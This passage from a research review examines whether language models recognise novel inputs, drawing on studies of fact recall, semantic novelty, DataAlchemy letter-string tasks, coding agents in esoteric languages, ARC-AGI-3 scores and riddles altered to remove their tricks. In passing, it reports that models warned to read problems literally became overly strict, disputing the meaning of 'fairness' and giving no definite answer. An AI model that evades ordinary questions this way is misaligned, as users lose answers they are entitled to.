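The first is how they chose the unseen questions. To remove facts the models might have known, they dropped every question that any of the three models answered correctly at least once in 11 attempts without the options. This left only questions the models were bad at. Without the filter, the 32B model's verdicts were right 67% and 64% of the time.

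The second problem is that a model can score well by approving every answer if most of its answers are right. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for the balance of right and wrong answers. The table compares the 32B model's scores with a baseline in the last column, which is the score from labelling every answer "correct" or every answer "incorrect", whichever is higher.

| Questions | Answers correct | Verdicts correct | Best single verdict |
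|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, academic | 83.0% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Seen, web | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Unseen news quiz, filtered | 43.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Unseen current events, filtered | 43.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| Unseen news quiz, unfiltered | 41.8% | 66.9% | 58.2% |
| Unseen current events, unfiltered | 60.5% | 64.3% | 60.5% |

On seen facts, the model's verdicts were hardly more accurate than calling every answer correct. They were clearly more accurate than giving every answer whichever single verdict was right most often only on the unfiltered news quiz, where the facts were supposedly new. *LUMOS* is therefore good evidence that factual accuracy depends on exposure, but weak evidence that self-checking works on familiar facts and fails on unfamiliar ones. Judging whether an answer is correct is also different from judging whether its subject is new.

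### Facts a model can verify but not produce

A model that can't produce a fact may still have a trace of it. People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a similar difference between recognition and recall in language models. They invented 150 facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari", and wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each. They trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, two sizes from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

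After each pass through the sentences, the researchers tested generation by asking an open question, such as what cures the disease. They tested verification by proposing a true or false answer and asking whether it was right. Verification improved first in every model. For a time, models judged proposed answers with accuracy well above chance but almost never produced the answer themselves. The gap usually closed with more training, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end.

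When Davidson and colleagues proposed Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, the models' accuracy stayed close to its level before training. This suggests that the models had learned to link the drug to its disease, rather than merely to favor the new words. The test isn't strict, though, since a model may have learned enough about malaria to reject any invented drug.

Next, the researchers continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models soon lost the ability to produce the invented facts, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. The probability the models assigned to the original training sentences fell along with their ability to produce the facts. This matters for membership inference, which relies on such probabilities, because a model can still tell true statements of a text's content from false ones after the text itself has become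 less probable to it.

Asking a model to verify an answer is also an imperfect test of what it knows now. Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers to the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then produced the new answers, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old. They seem to have judged answers by what they had seen in training as well as by what was currently true. If the shop's supply contract changed and its model learned the new terms this way, the model might state the new rule correctly and still approve a refund under the old one.

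Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models. Because these models' training data isn't public, the researchers couldn't count exposures, so they used subjects that the web covers to different degrees: S&P 500 closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify the older and more obscure facts. They could verify facts with more coverage, and could both produce and verify those with the most. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

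The same models showed a weaker form of the confusion over updated facts. Given a song and a position in the American singles chart for a particular week, they were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position in a neighbouring week than if it was picked at random from the top ten.

The controlled results come from short, clean sentences added after the main training, so ordinary pretraining may require quite a different number of exposures. The results still show that a model's failure to answer is poor evidence that it was never trained on the fact. In verification, the model is also given a proposed answer to check, whereas nobody handling the supplier's request proposes the right relation to it.

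### Measuring distance by meaning

Researchers can also leave the model aside and search its training data. The counts of token runs by Merrill and colleagues treat every paraphrase as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, instead compare texts by meaning. They define the novelty of a text y with respect to a corpus C as its distance from the closest document d:

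N(y) = min_{d ∈ C} (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)))

Here φ turns a text into an embedding, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Texts whose embeddings point in the same direction have a distance of 0, even if they share few words.

The calculation takes three steps, because an exact comparison with every passage would be too slow:

1. A fast search compares the text's embedding with those of all the passages in the corpus, each up to 512 tokens long, and keeps the 100 closest.
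2. A slower model splits the text and those passages into smaller pieces, compares them token by token, and records the highest similarity for each piece of the text.
3. The researchers divide this similarity by the median for human writing on similar material that is not in the corpus.

The last step is necessary because even new human writing resembles something in a large corpus, and how closely varies with its length and subject. A score of 1 means that a text is as close to the corpus as new human writing typically is, and a higher score means that it is closer. The index for the two corpora takes up about 20 terabytes, and the whole project used roughly 8,000 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Once the index exists, each further analysis takes little computation.

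Davydov and colleagues applied the method to text written by SmolLM and SmolLM2, two small model families with public training data. Further training to follow instructions generally moved correct answers away from the corpus, most clearly in SmolLM2. A person asked to pick the more novel or creative answer in each of 149 pairs agreed with the score 83% of the time. The study measured outputs, but a tester could apply the method to an incoming request in the same way.

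However, it would probably miss the supplier's request because the wording is so ordinary. The method can also give different scores to texts that have the same structure. In one of the paper's examples, two versions of SmolLM2 solve a problem about a car travelling at half the speed of another. Both halve 60 to get 30 and then divide 480 by 30, in nearly the same words. One solution scores 1.31 and the other 0.73, so by this measure the first is closer to the corpus than typical human writing and the second is further away. Nonsense is also far from everything in the corpus, so for the benchmark tests Davydov and colleagues kept only answers that were correct or, in the rewriting task, close enough to a reference text.

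### Unseen documents and unseen structures

Training on similar documents can make a model better at predicting a document it has never seen. In the twin experiment, scientific papers that were never inserted gained 0.042 in log-probability per token between the original run and the new one, nearly twice the 0.023 that insertion itself added for papers. About 90% of the inserted text was papers, and the new run apparently produced a model that was better at predicting papers in general. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that were in neither run with unseen StackExchange posts, their test wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of the time that the papers had been in the training data. The supplier's message could likewise look familiar because the model has learned from so many other refund requests.

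Conversely, a question can be new to a model even though its structure is familiar. The 32B model in *LUMOS* solved 90% of a set of school mathematics problems from its training data at the first attempt, and 88% of problems from the same source that were not in the training data. Having seen the exact problem made little difference because the methods were familiar. The difference was far larger for facts, which a model can't work out by a method if it hasn't seen the answer.

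The traces also depend partly on form. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset them, and later measured the effect on text extracted from the PDF versions. Although the content was the same, the effect was only about 35% as large as on the LaTeX text, with a wide margin of error. If much of a trace doesn't carry over to another rendering of the same paper, its presence or absence is weak evidence of whether the model has encountered the underlying relations in some other setting.

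Showing that a structure was absent from training is harder still, because no list of words covers every way to describe it. A claimant who must bear the loss could appear in an insurance dispute, a family quarrel or a novel, without any mention of refunds. Researchers could adapt the twin design to look for a trace of such a relation. They would insert documents that share the relation but cover many subjects, then measure the gain on new documents that apply it to a subject absent from the inserted ones. As a control, they would use documents on that subject with a different relation. None of these four studies ran that experiment.

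## Performance on tasks designed to be new

Researchers can be sure that a structure was absent from training if they write all the training data themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with DataAlchemy, an artificial environment of letter strings and simple operations on them. They trained small language models on it from scratch, so they knew exactly which operations and combinations of operations each model's training data contained.

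Most of the experiments use two operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. Shifting moves the first letter to the end. Rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and shifting that gives CCYRN. The model receives a string and the names of two operations, writes the result of the first, and then writes its answer. This is a miniature version of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

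The models got the whole sequence right every time when the combination of operations had occurred in training. They got it right in 0.01% of cases when both operations were familiar but the combination was new, and never when one or both operations were new. The failure on new combinations of familiar operations is more informative than the failure on new operations, because the model receives only an operation's name, and nobody could work out from an unfamiliar name what the operation does.

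### Right steps, wrong answers

In one test, the training data contained rotation followed by a shift, a shift followed by rotation, and two shifts, so the models had practised rotation as both a first and a second step. Zhao and colleagues then asked for two rotations. Each rotation moves a letter 13 places through the alphabet, so two of them restore the original string. The models wrote the correct intermediate string every time (NCCYR for APPLE), but their final answers were almost always wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to copying the most similar sequence from training, rotation followed by a shift, which would turn APPLE into CCYRN. This is an almost pure example of the Einstellung effect, because the models followed a practised procedure even though the instructions named a different operation.

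The few correct answers were accidents, because a model that applies the wrong operation sometimes still gets the right result. For example, rotating ANAN gives NANA, and so does shifting it. The two operations give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which accounts for the reported 0.01% after rounding.

The opposite pattern occurred when models trained only on rotation followed by a shift had to do the shift first. They got every answer right despite getting every intermediate string wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the models could keep to the old order and still arrive at CCYRN. Anyone scoring only the answers would have concluded that the models could handle the new order. Zhao and colleagues then paired the shift with reversal of the string, where the order does matter, and models trained on one order scored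 0% on the other.

The models had no way to write that a combination was new, because their training texts contained only letters, operation names and a few markers. Zhao and colleagues scored the text the models produced, so these results can't show whether the models registered the change internally. A detector based on the models' output probabilities might still have separated old combinations from new ones.

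The models quickly learned to handle unseen combinations when these made up about 15 in every 100,000 examples in further training. For failures on new strings, as opposed to new operations, further training worked when the added strings were close to the test strings, but hardly helped when they were three edits away.

This makes it harder to say what counts as a new structure. Just 15 examples in 100,000 were enough to make a combination familiar to these models, and a collection of trillions of tokens contains rare combinations of almost everything. But the same share of a trillion tokens would be 150 million tokens, so the result doesn't mean that a handful of examples is enough for a large model.

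### A bound on the error

Zhao and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. Let R_test be the model's average loss on the test distribution, R̂_train its average loss on n training examples, and B the largest possible loss on one example. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of cases. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

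Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so B is 1 and the average loss is the error rate. Suppose also that a model makes no errors on 100,000 training examples and δ is 0.05. The last term is then about 0.004. If Δ is 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 20.4%. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the middle term alone is 1, so the theorem no longer rules out any error rate.

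The new combinations in DataAlchemy lie well past that point. Each prompt names its operations, so no prompt with a new combination appears in training, and Δ is 1. The bound then permits an error rate of 200%. For a loss between 0 and B, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, but removing it only lowers the limit to 100%. The last term is also flawed, because it treats the model as fixed before the training examples were drawn. In any case, an upper limit on error can't prove that a model must fail.

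The bound is no more useful to the shop. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 live requests come from suppliers, that none did in training, and that nothing else has changed. Δ is then 0.002, and the middle term allows the error rate to rise by 0.4 percentage points. Getting every supplier's request wrong would raise it by only 0.2 points, so the guarantee would hold even if the model failed on all the new requests.

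### Small models and letter strings

Zhao and colleagues anticipated the objection that tiny models working on letter strings reveal little about the most capable models. The models they trained from scratch ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and all failed in similar ways. They also fine-tuned two general-purpose models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. Both were perfect on combinations from the fine-tuning data, but on new combinations of familiar operations, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%.

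So within this range, size doesn't help much. But the range stops far below the frontier, and the fine-tuning may have caused the failure. When every training example has two steps, a model isn't penalized for always writing two. After such training, Llama and Qwen both scored 0% on one-step tasks, which are easier than the two-step tasks they had mastered. On three-step tasks, they scored 0% and 0.26% respectively. They had learned a two-step template, but no single template would work for a frontier model, which trains on thousands of kinds of task. DataAlchemy is therefore good evidence of how narrow training affects a model, but weak evidence about broadly trained models.

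In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 letter-string problems such as "If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of their analogy tasks. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) objected that the ordinary alphabet appears throughout the training data. They shuffled the alphabet, or replaced it with arbitrary symbols, and gave the new order in the prompt. People remained accurate, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse.

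Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled problems also test counting, because finding a letter's successor in an arbitrary list requires keeping track of positions. Language models of the time were bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did. A fall in accuracy on an unfamiliar version is therefore hard to interpret, because that version usually requires some extra skill too. The result doesn't prove that GPT-4 reasons by analogy as people do. The researchers had to give GPT-4 the code tool, but newer models working as agents use such tools routinely, and this changes how they deal with unfamiliar symbols.

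### Coding agents in obscure languages

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on EsoLang-Bench, a set of programming problems in languages that people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. A Brainfuck program consists of single-character commands that move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can run through it in any direction. The other two languages were Whitespace, written in spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays.

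The problems are ordinary, such as sorting whole numbers or finding a greatest common divisor, and models solve nearly all of them in Python. Each agent worked through 80 problems per language in a fixed order. It could edit files and run its programs without limit, but could submit only three attempts per problem. An attempt counted as correct if it passed all six hidden tests.

The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved. The last column shows each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to well-known Python projects.

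| Agent | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Mean of four languages | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3 | 13.8 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

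The six agents' scores differed by up to 7 percentage points on the Python repairs and up to 88 points on the obscure languages, so high scores on familiar work were a poor guide to how well an agent would adapt. Since early 2026 at the latest, the best agents have been able to adapt almost completely, at least when they can run their programs and read the errors.

The two strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand, a technique called metaprogramming. They reused parts of these generators from one problem to the next. In one case, Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. A Python program can refer to memory cells by name, so the programmer doesn't have to remember where the pointer is after every change, as they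 would when writing Brainfuck by hand.

When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. The generators didn't need to be in Python, since GPT-5.4 did just as well with generators in Rust.

The researchers also tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. Written advice to build a generator and test it locally hardly helped. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. With a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7. Since the advice had already told these agents how to proceed, their remaining failures came from trouble carrying out the method rather than from failing to recognize that the tasks were new.

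Sharma and colleagues show that these languages are orders of magnitude rarer in public code than mainstream ones. They don't claim that the languages were absent from training, and Brainfuck has been on the web for decades.

### Whether a change of strategy is recognition

Switching from handwritten code to a generator counts as recognising that the language is new only if the newness caused the switch. There are two simpler explanations, one of which is feedback. In the example above, Opus 4.6 switched after its program had failed the hidden tests, and a failed test is a reason to try something else even in a familiar language.

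The other explanation is tedium. A programmer who knows a verbose file format may still generate it with a script, because it is easy to make mistakes writing it by hand. The agents' choices fit this explanation quite well. Metaprogramming was most prominent in the two languages where programs written directly are long and easy to break. Whitespace and Shakespeare are obscure too, but solutions in them are often short or orderly enough to write directly. If unfamiliarity alone had caused the switch to metaprogramming, it should have been about as common in all four languages.

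An experiment could separate these causes by giving agents a common language that is tedious to write and a rare one that is easy, then recording what they do before the first error message. If they switched to another language only when given the rare one, that would be evidence that they recognized it as unfamiliar. Even then, the language's name would signal the novelty from the start, whereas an altered riddle that reads like the original contains no such cue.

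### Games without rules

ARC-AGI-3 goes further by giving no instructions. It is the third in a series of tests run by the ARC Prize foundation, and consists of small computer games designed to be unfamiliar. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions at each turn. It has to work out which cells form an object, what each action does and what counts as winning.

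The score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number needed by people who were also playing for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished.

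Models failed almost completely on ARC-AGI-3 at first, with a best score of 0.51% at its launch in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and later that month ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Opus 5. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

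Part of this rise comes from a change in the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries its notes from one turn to the next. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) showed that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could retain its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepts such settings if they are open to all customers and were not developed for the benchmark, according to his quoted remarks in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (The Decoder). ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups. The newest scores on the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual competition.

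| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the best score still rose from under 1% to over 80% in about eight months.

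With its provider's settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its score on the standard harness with maximum effort. Much of the shortfall on the standard harness therefore came from losing track of earlier work rather than from the tasks being new, just as part of the trouble with shuffled alphabets came from counting. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar effect on the public games when they had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what had happened so far. GPT-5.6 scored 95% this way, compared with an official result of 13% on the same games.

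A model doesn't have to be large either. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series. Many of the models that failed in DataAlchemy were larger, so size alone can't explain their failure.

These results refute the strong claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data. With its provider's settings, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a compact notation for the games to record the lengths of moving parts, the positions of controls and the order of planned moves. Some similar games have been public since March, so later models may have trained on them, which would make the test less new to those models. The games also use common elements such as mazes,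 switches and moving guards, and a player who has met many of these can make good guesses about how they work. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Novelty that the test gives away

The games are a weaker test of whether a model recognizes novelty, because all of them are supposed to be new. An agent that treats everything as unfamiliar and explores before acting will do well without telling new from old. The games include no familiar cases that an agent could wrongly flag as new, so nobody can compute a false-positive rate or an AUROC. By contrast, nearly all requests to the shop's model are routine, and investigating each one as if it were a new game would cost more than the kettles are worth.

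ARC Prize's replays offer more direct evidence because they show each action beside the model's written reasoning. In 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize found cases in which a model formed a wrong idea of the game and failed to abandon it. In one common failure, the model understood a local effect but misunderstood the game as a whole. Luchins's participants had a similar difficulty when they kept using the long recipe. Their fixed idea came from practice problems, but the replays don't establish whether the models' ideas came from training or from the first few moves.

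By September, some agents could check for this kind of error. In one setup, Astra could run code while playing a maze game with guards and patrols. It wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrol movement, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. An agent can use a mismatch to detect that its current idea of the game is wrong, whether or not the game resembles anything in training.

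But the method only works when a mistake has an unexpected result. A wrong move in the maze leaves the player somewhere unexpected. When the shop's model mistakenly pays the supplier, nothing unexpected happens. The refund goes through, the ticket closes and the customer is satisfied, as the model would predict for an ordinary refund.

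## Familiar problems with a decisive detail changed

People can make a new problem by editing an old one. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the listener has to explain how. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. But someone who knows the riddle and reads the new version carelessly may still answer that the horse is named Friday.

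Researchers build tests from pairs like this. They take a known problem, change the detail that determines the answer, and compare a model's accuracy on the two versions. The versions share their topic, length and most of their wording, so these cannot explain a difference in accuracy. For the shop, a pair would be the same message about a cracked kettle, sent once from a customer's account and once from the supplier's.

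*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that paraphrasing a problem is a useful companion test. A model that recalls a stored answer is likely to keep giving it after a small edit that changes the meaning, but it may fail when only the wording changes. A model that works out the answer should change it only when the meaning changes.

Most of the altered problems are easy, and they are new only in that they pair the wording of a famous riddle with a common method. As in Luchins's ninth jar problem, the practised solution fails but a simpler one works.

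### Riddles with the trick removed

For *The Riddle Riddle*, a Princeton University study from June 2026, researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the straightforward answer became the right one. In one riddle they tested, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday or Monday. They changed another riddle from what has keys but can't open locks (a piano) to what has keys and can open them (a locksmith, for example).

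Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the responses, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 responses.

The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A group of 100 people, who answered six items each, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick where there was none. The models responded to the change to some extent, since they gave trick answers to 83% of the genuine riddles but only 50% of the altered ones. The marking was lenient and accepted the answer that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday.

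The researchers then checked which riddles the models had memorised. They gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. A model that had never seen the riddle would be unlikely to guess the rest exactly, so a near-exact continuation is good evidence of memorisation. The last column of the table shows the share of the 30 riddles that each model continued nearly word for word.

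| Model | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Genuine riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
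| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered twin. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the genuine riddle and by 0.76 for the twin. For a model with a 50% chance of solving each, that increase would raise its chance on the genuine riddle to 59% and lower its chance on the twin to 43%. This is the study's best evidence for an Einstellung effect, because it links the errors to the specific riddles a model recalls.

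Remembering the original riddle doesn't make the error inevitable, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the same share of the riddles, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered ones and Opus 35%. Gemini gave the old trick answer to about 3% of the altered riddles, while Opus did so for 78%.

The study doesn't explain this difference. The researchers say no model used extended reasoning, a long form of chain-of-thought reasoning, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen and left the other models at their providers' default settings. Some models reason by default, so it is hard to rule out that reasoning helped Gemini.

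The comparison with people is also imperfect. The researchers dropped eight trials because the participant already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants were mostly meeting the riddles for the first time. Someone who has never heard the riddle about a horse called Friday has no stored answer to misapply. The human results show that the altered riddles are easy for people new to them, but not how people who know the originals by heart would do. The studies of water jars and chess suggest that such people would make some of the same mistakes.

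### Memory or inability

A model may also fail an altered problem because it can't solve it. To separate the two explanations, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) added a third version of some problems in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They first edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious, calling the results "unpuzzles". They then had models rewrite 64 of the unpuzzles in a different setting with the same logic, and checked the rewrites themselves.

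One of the original problems concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts stays the same or changes by 3. For only one colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach 0, which is possible only if their difference was a multiple of 3 at the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

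The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon. The reworded version has the same logic but is about football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third.

On the full set of 97, every model did worse on the unpuzzles than on the puzzles. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 (87.6% versus 74.2%) to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (79.4% versus 17.5%). The table shows results for the 64 puzzles that have all three versions.

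| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All the models tested did better on the reworded versions, by 5 to 19 points, so the familiar wording had made them miss problems they could otherwise solve. GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost, but o1 regained only 9 of 27. The models may simply be unable to solve some of the remaining problems. They may miss others because of the original puzzle, since a story about fans who meet in pairs and switch teams could still prompt them to use the chameleons' solution.

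Four people also checked the solutions for material from the original puzzle. They found some in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer along with almost the whole solution to the original puzzle.

o1 gave the right answer to the chameleon problem, but its argument was wrong. It applied the reasoning about remainders, found that this no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that one was possible. But an outcome that this reasoning doesn't rule out may still be impossible. As with the letter strings in DataAlchemy, anyone who marked only the answers would have missed that the model had reused a familiar method.

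### Whether the model assumes a misquotation

Some of these errors may come from trying to answer the question the user meant to ask. Someone who asks how a cowboy could possibly arrive on Friday and leave on Monday has probably misremembered the riddle, since otherwise there would be no reason to ask. A model that answers the famous riddle may be correcting for that mistake, as a librarian does when they hear a slightly wrong title and fetch the book the reader wants.

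Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly in *Recitation over Reasoning*. Their collection, RoR-Bench, contains 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. Seventeen people found the original problems and edited them. Each edit had to change the solution method, not just the numbers, and leave only one reasonable answer. In one original, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h and meet after 300/130 (about 2.3) hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

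Accuracy on the text problems fell by an average of 52 percentage points across the models tested. Yan and colleagues tested whether the models were correcting what they took to be typos by starting the prompt with a warning that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow its literal meaning. They also tried giving the models worked examples, either the original problem and its solution or five other altered problems and their solutions.

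| Problems and prompt | o1 | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1% | 80.9% | 86.5% |
| Altered | 29.9% | 26.6% | 22.7% |
| Altered, with the warning | 41.0% | 37.2% | 26.3% |
| Altered, with the original as an example | 38.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| Altered, with five other altered problems | 43.9% | 38.5% | 27.8% |
| Altered, with the original and the warning | 49.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |

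The warning raised the scores of o1 and GPT-4.5 by about 11 points, so some of their errors may have come from assuming that the altered detail was a typo. It helped most other models less, and the average gap in scores between original and altered problems shrank from 52 to 47 points. Even with the best combination of warning and examples, the gap stayed above 30 points for each of the nine models in the main comparison.

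The result from including the original problem as an example is especially relevant to recognition, because the model had the precedent and the new case in one prompt and only needed to compare them. Accuracy rose by just 5 points on average, though presenting the original as an example may have encouraged the model to copy its method.

The warning also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models given the warning often became too strict about wording. For instance, when asked whether a game was fair, a model would question the definition of "fairness" and give no definite answer.

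Thirty-two of the altered text problems, such as which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows, had no solution. No model in the main comparison identified more than 15% of these as unsolvable. When given the warning and one example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58%, while DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 3% to 11%. GPT-4.5 could therefore detect many of these cases once it had a reason to expect them, but models in use rarely get such a hint.

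Telling a model that a problem has changed may not help if the model doesn't believe it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an altered version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model treated that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In another problem, a model changed "permanently infertile" rabbits into temporarily infertile ones, which let it use the Fibonacci sequence. Jang and colleagues call this pattern "input distrust". These examples show that models sometimes assume the prompt contains a mistake even when the user has clearly ruled one out.

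*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) has examples of both kinds. It contains 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles, with constraints, numbers or other details changed so that the answer is different. In one original, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. Two of the eight possible combinations avoid a collision, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variation, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the probability is 0. Several models answered 3/4, and one of them wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a reasonable guess, because a random choice needs more than one option.

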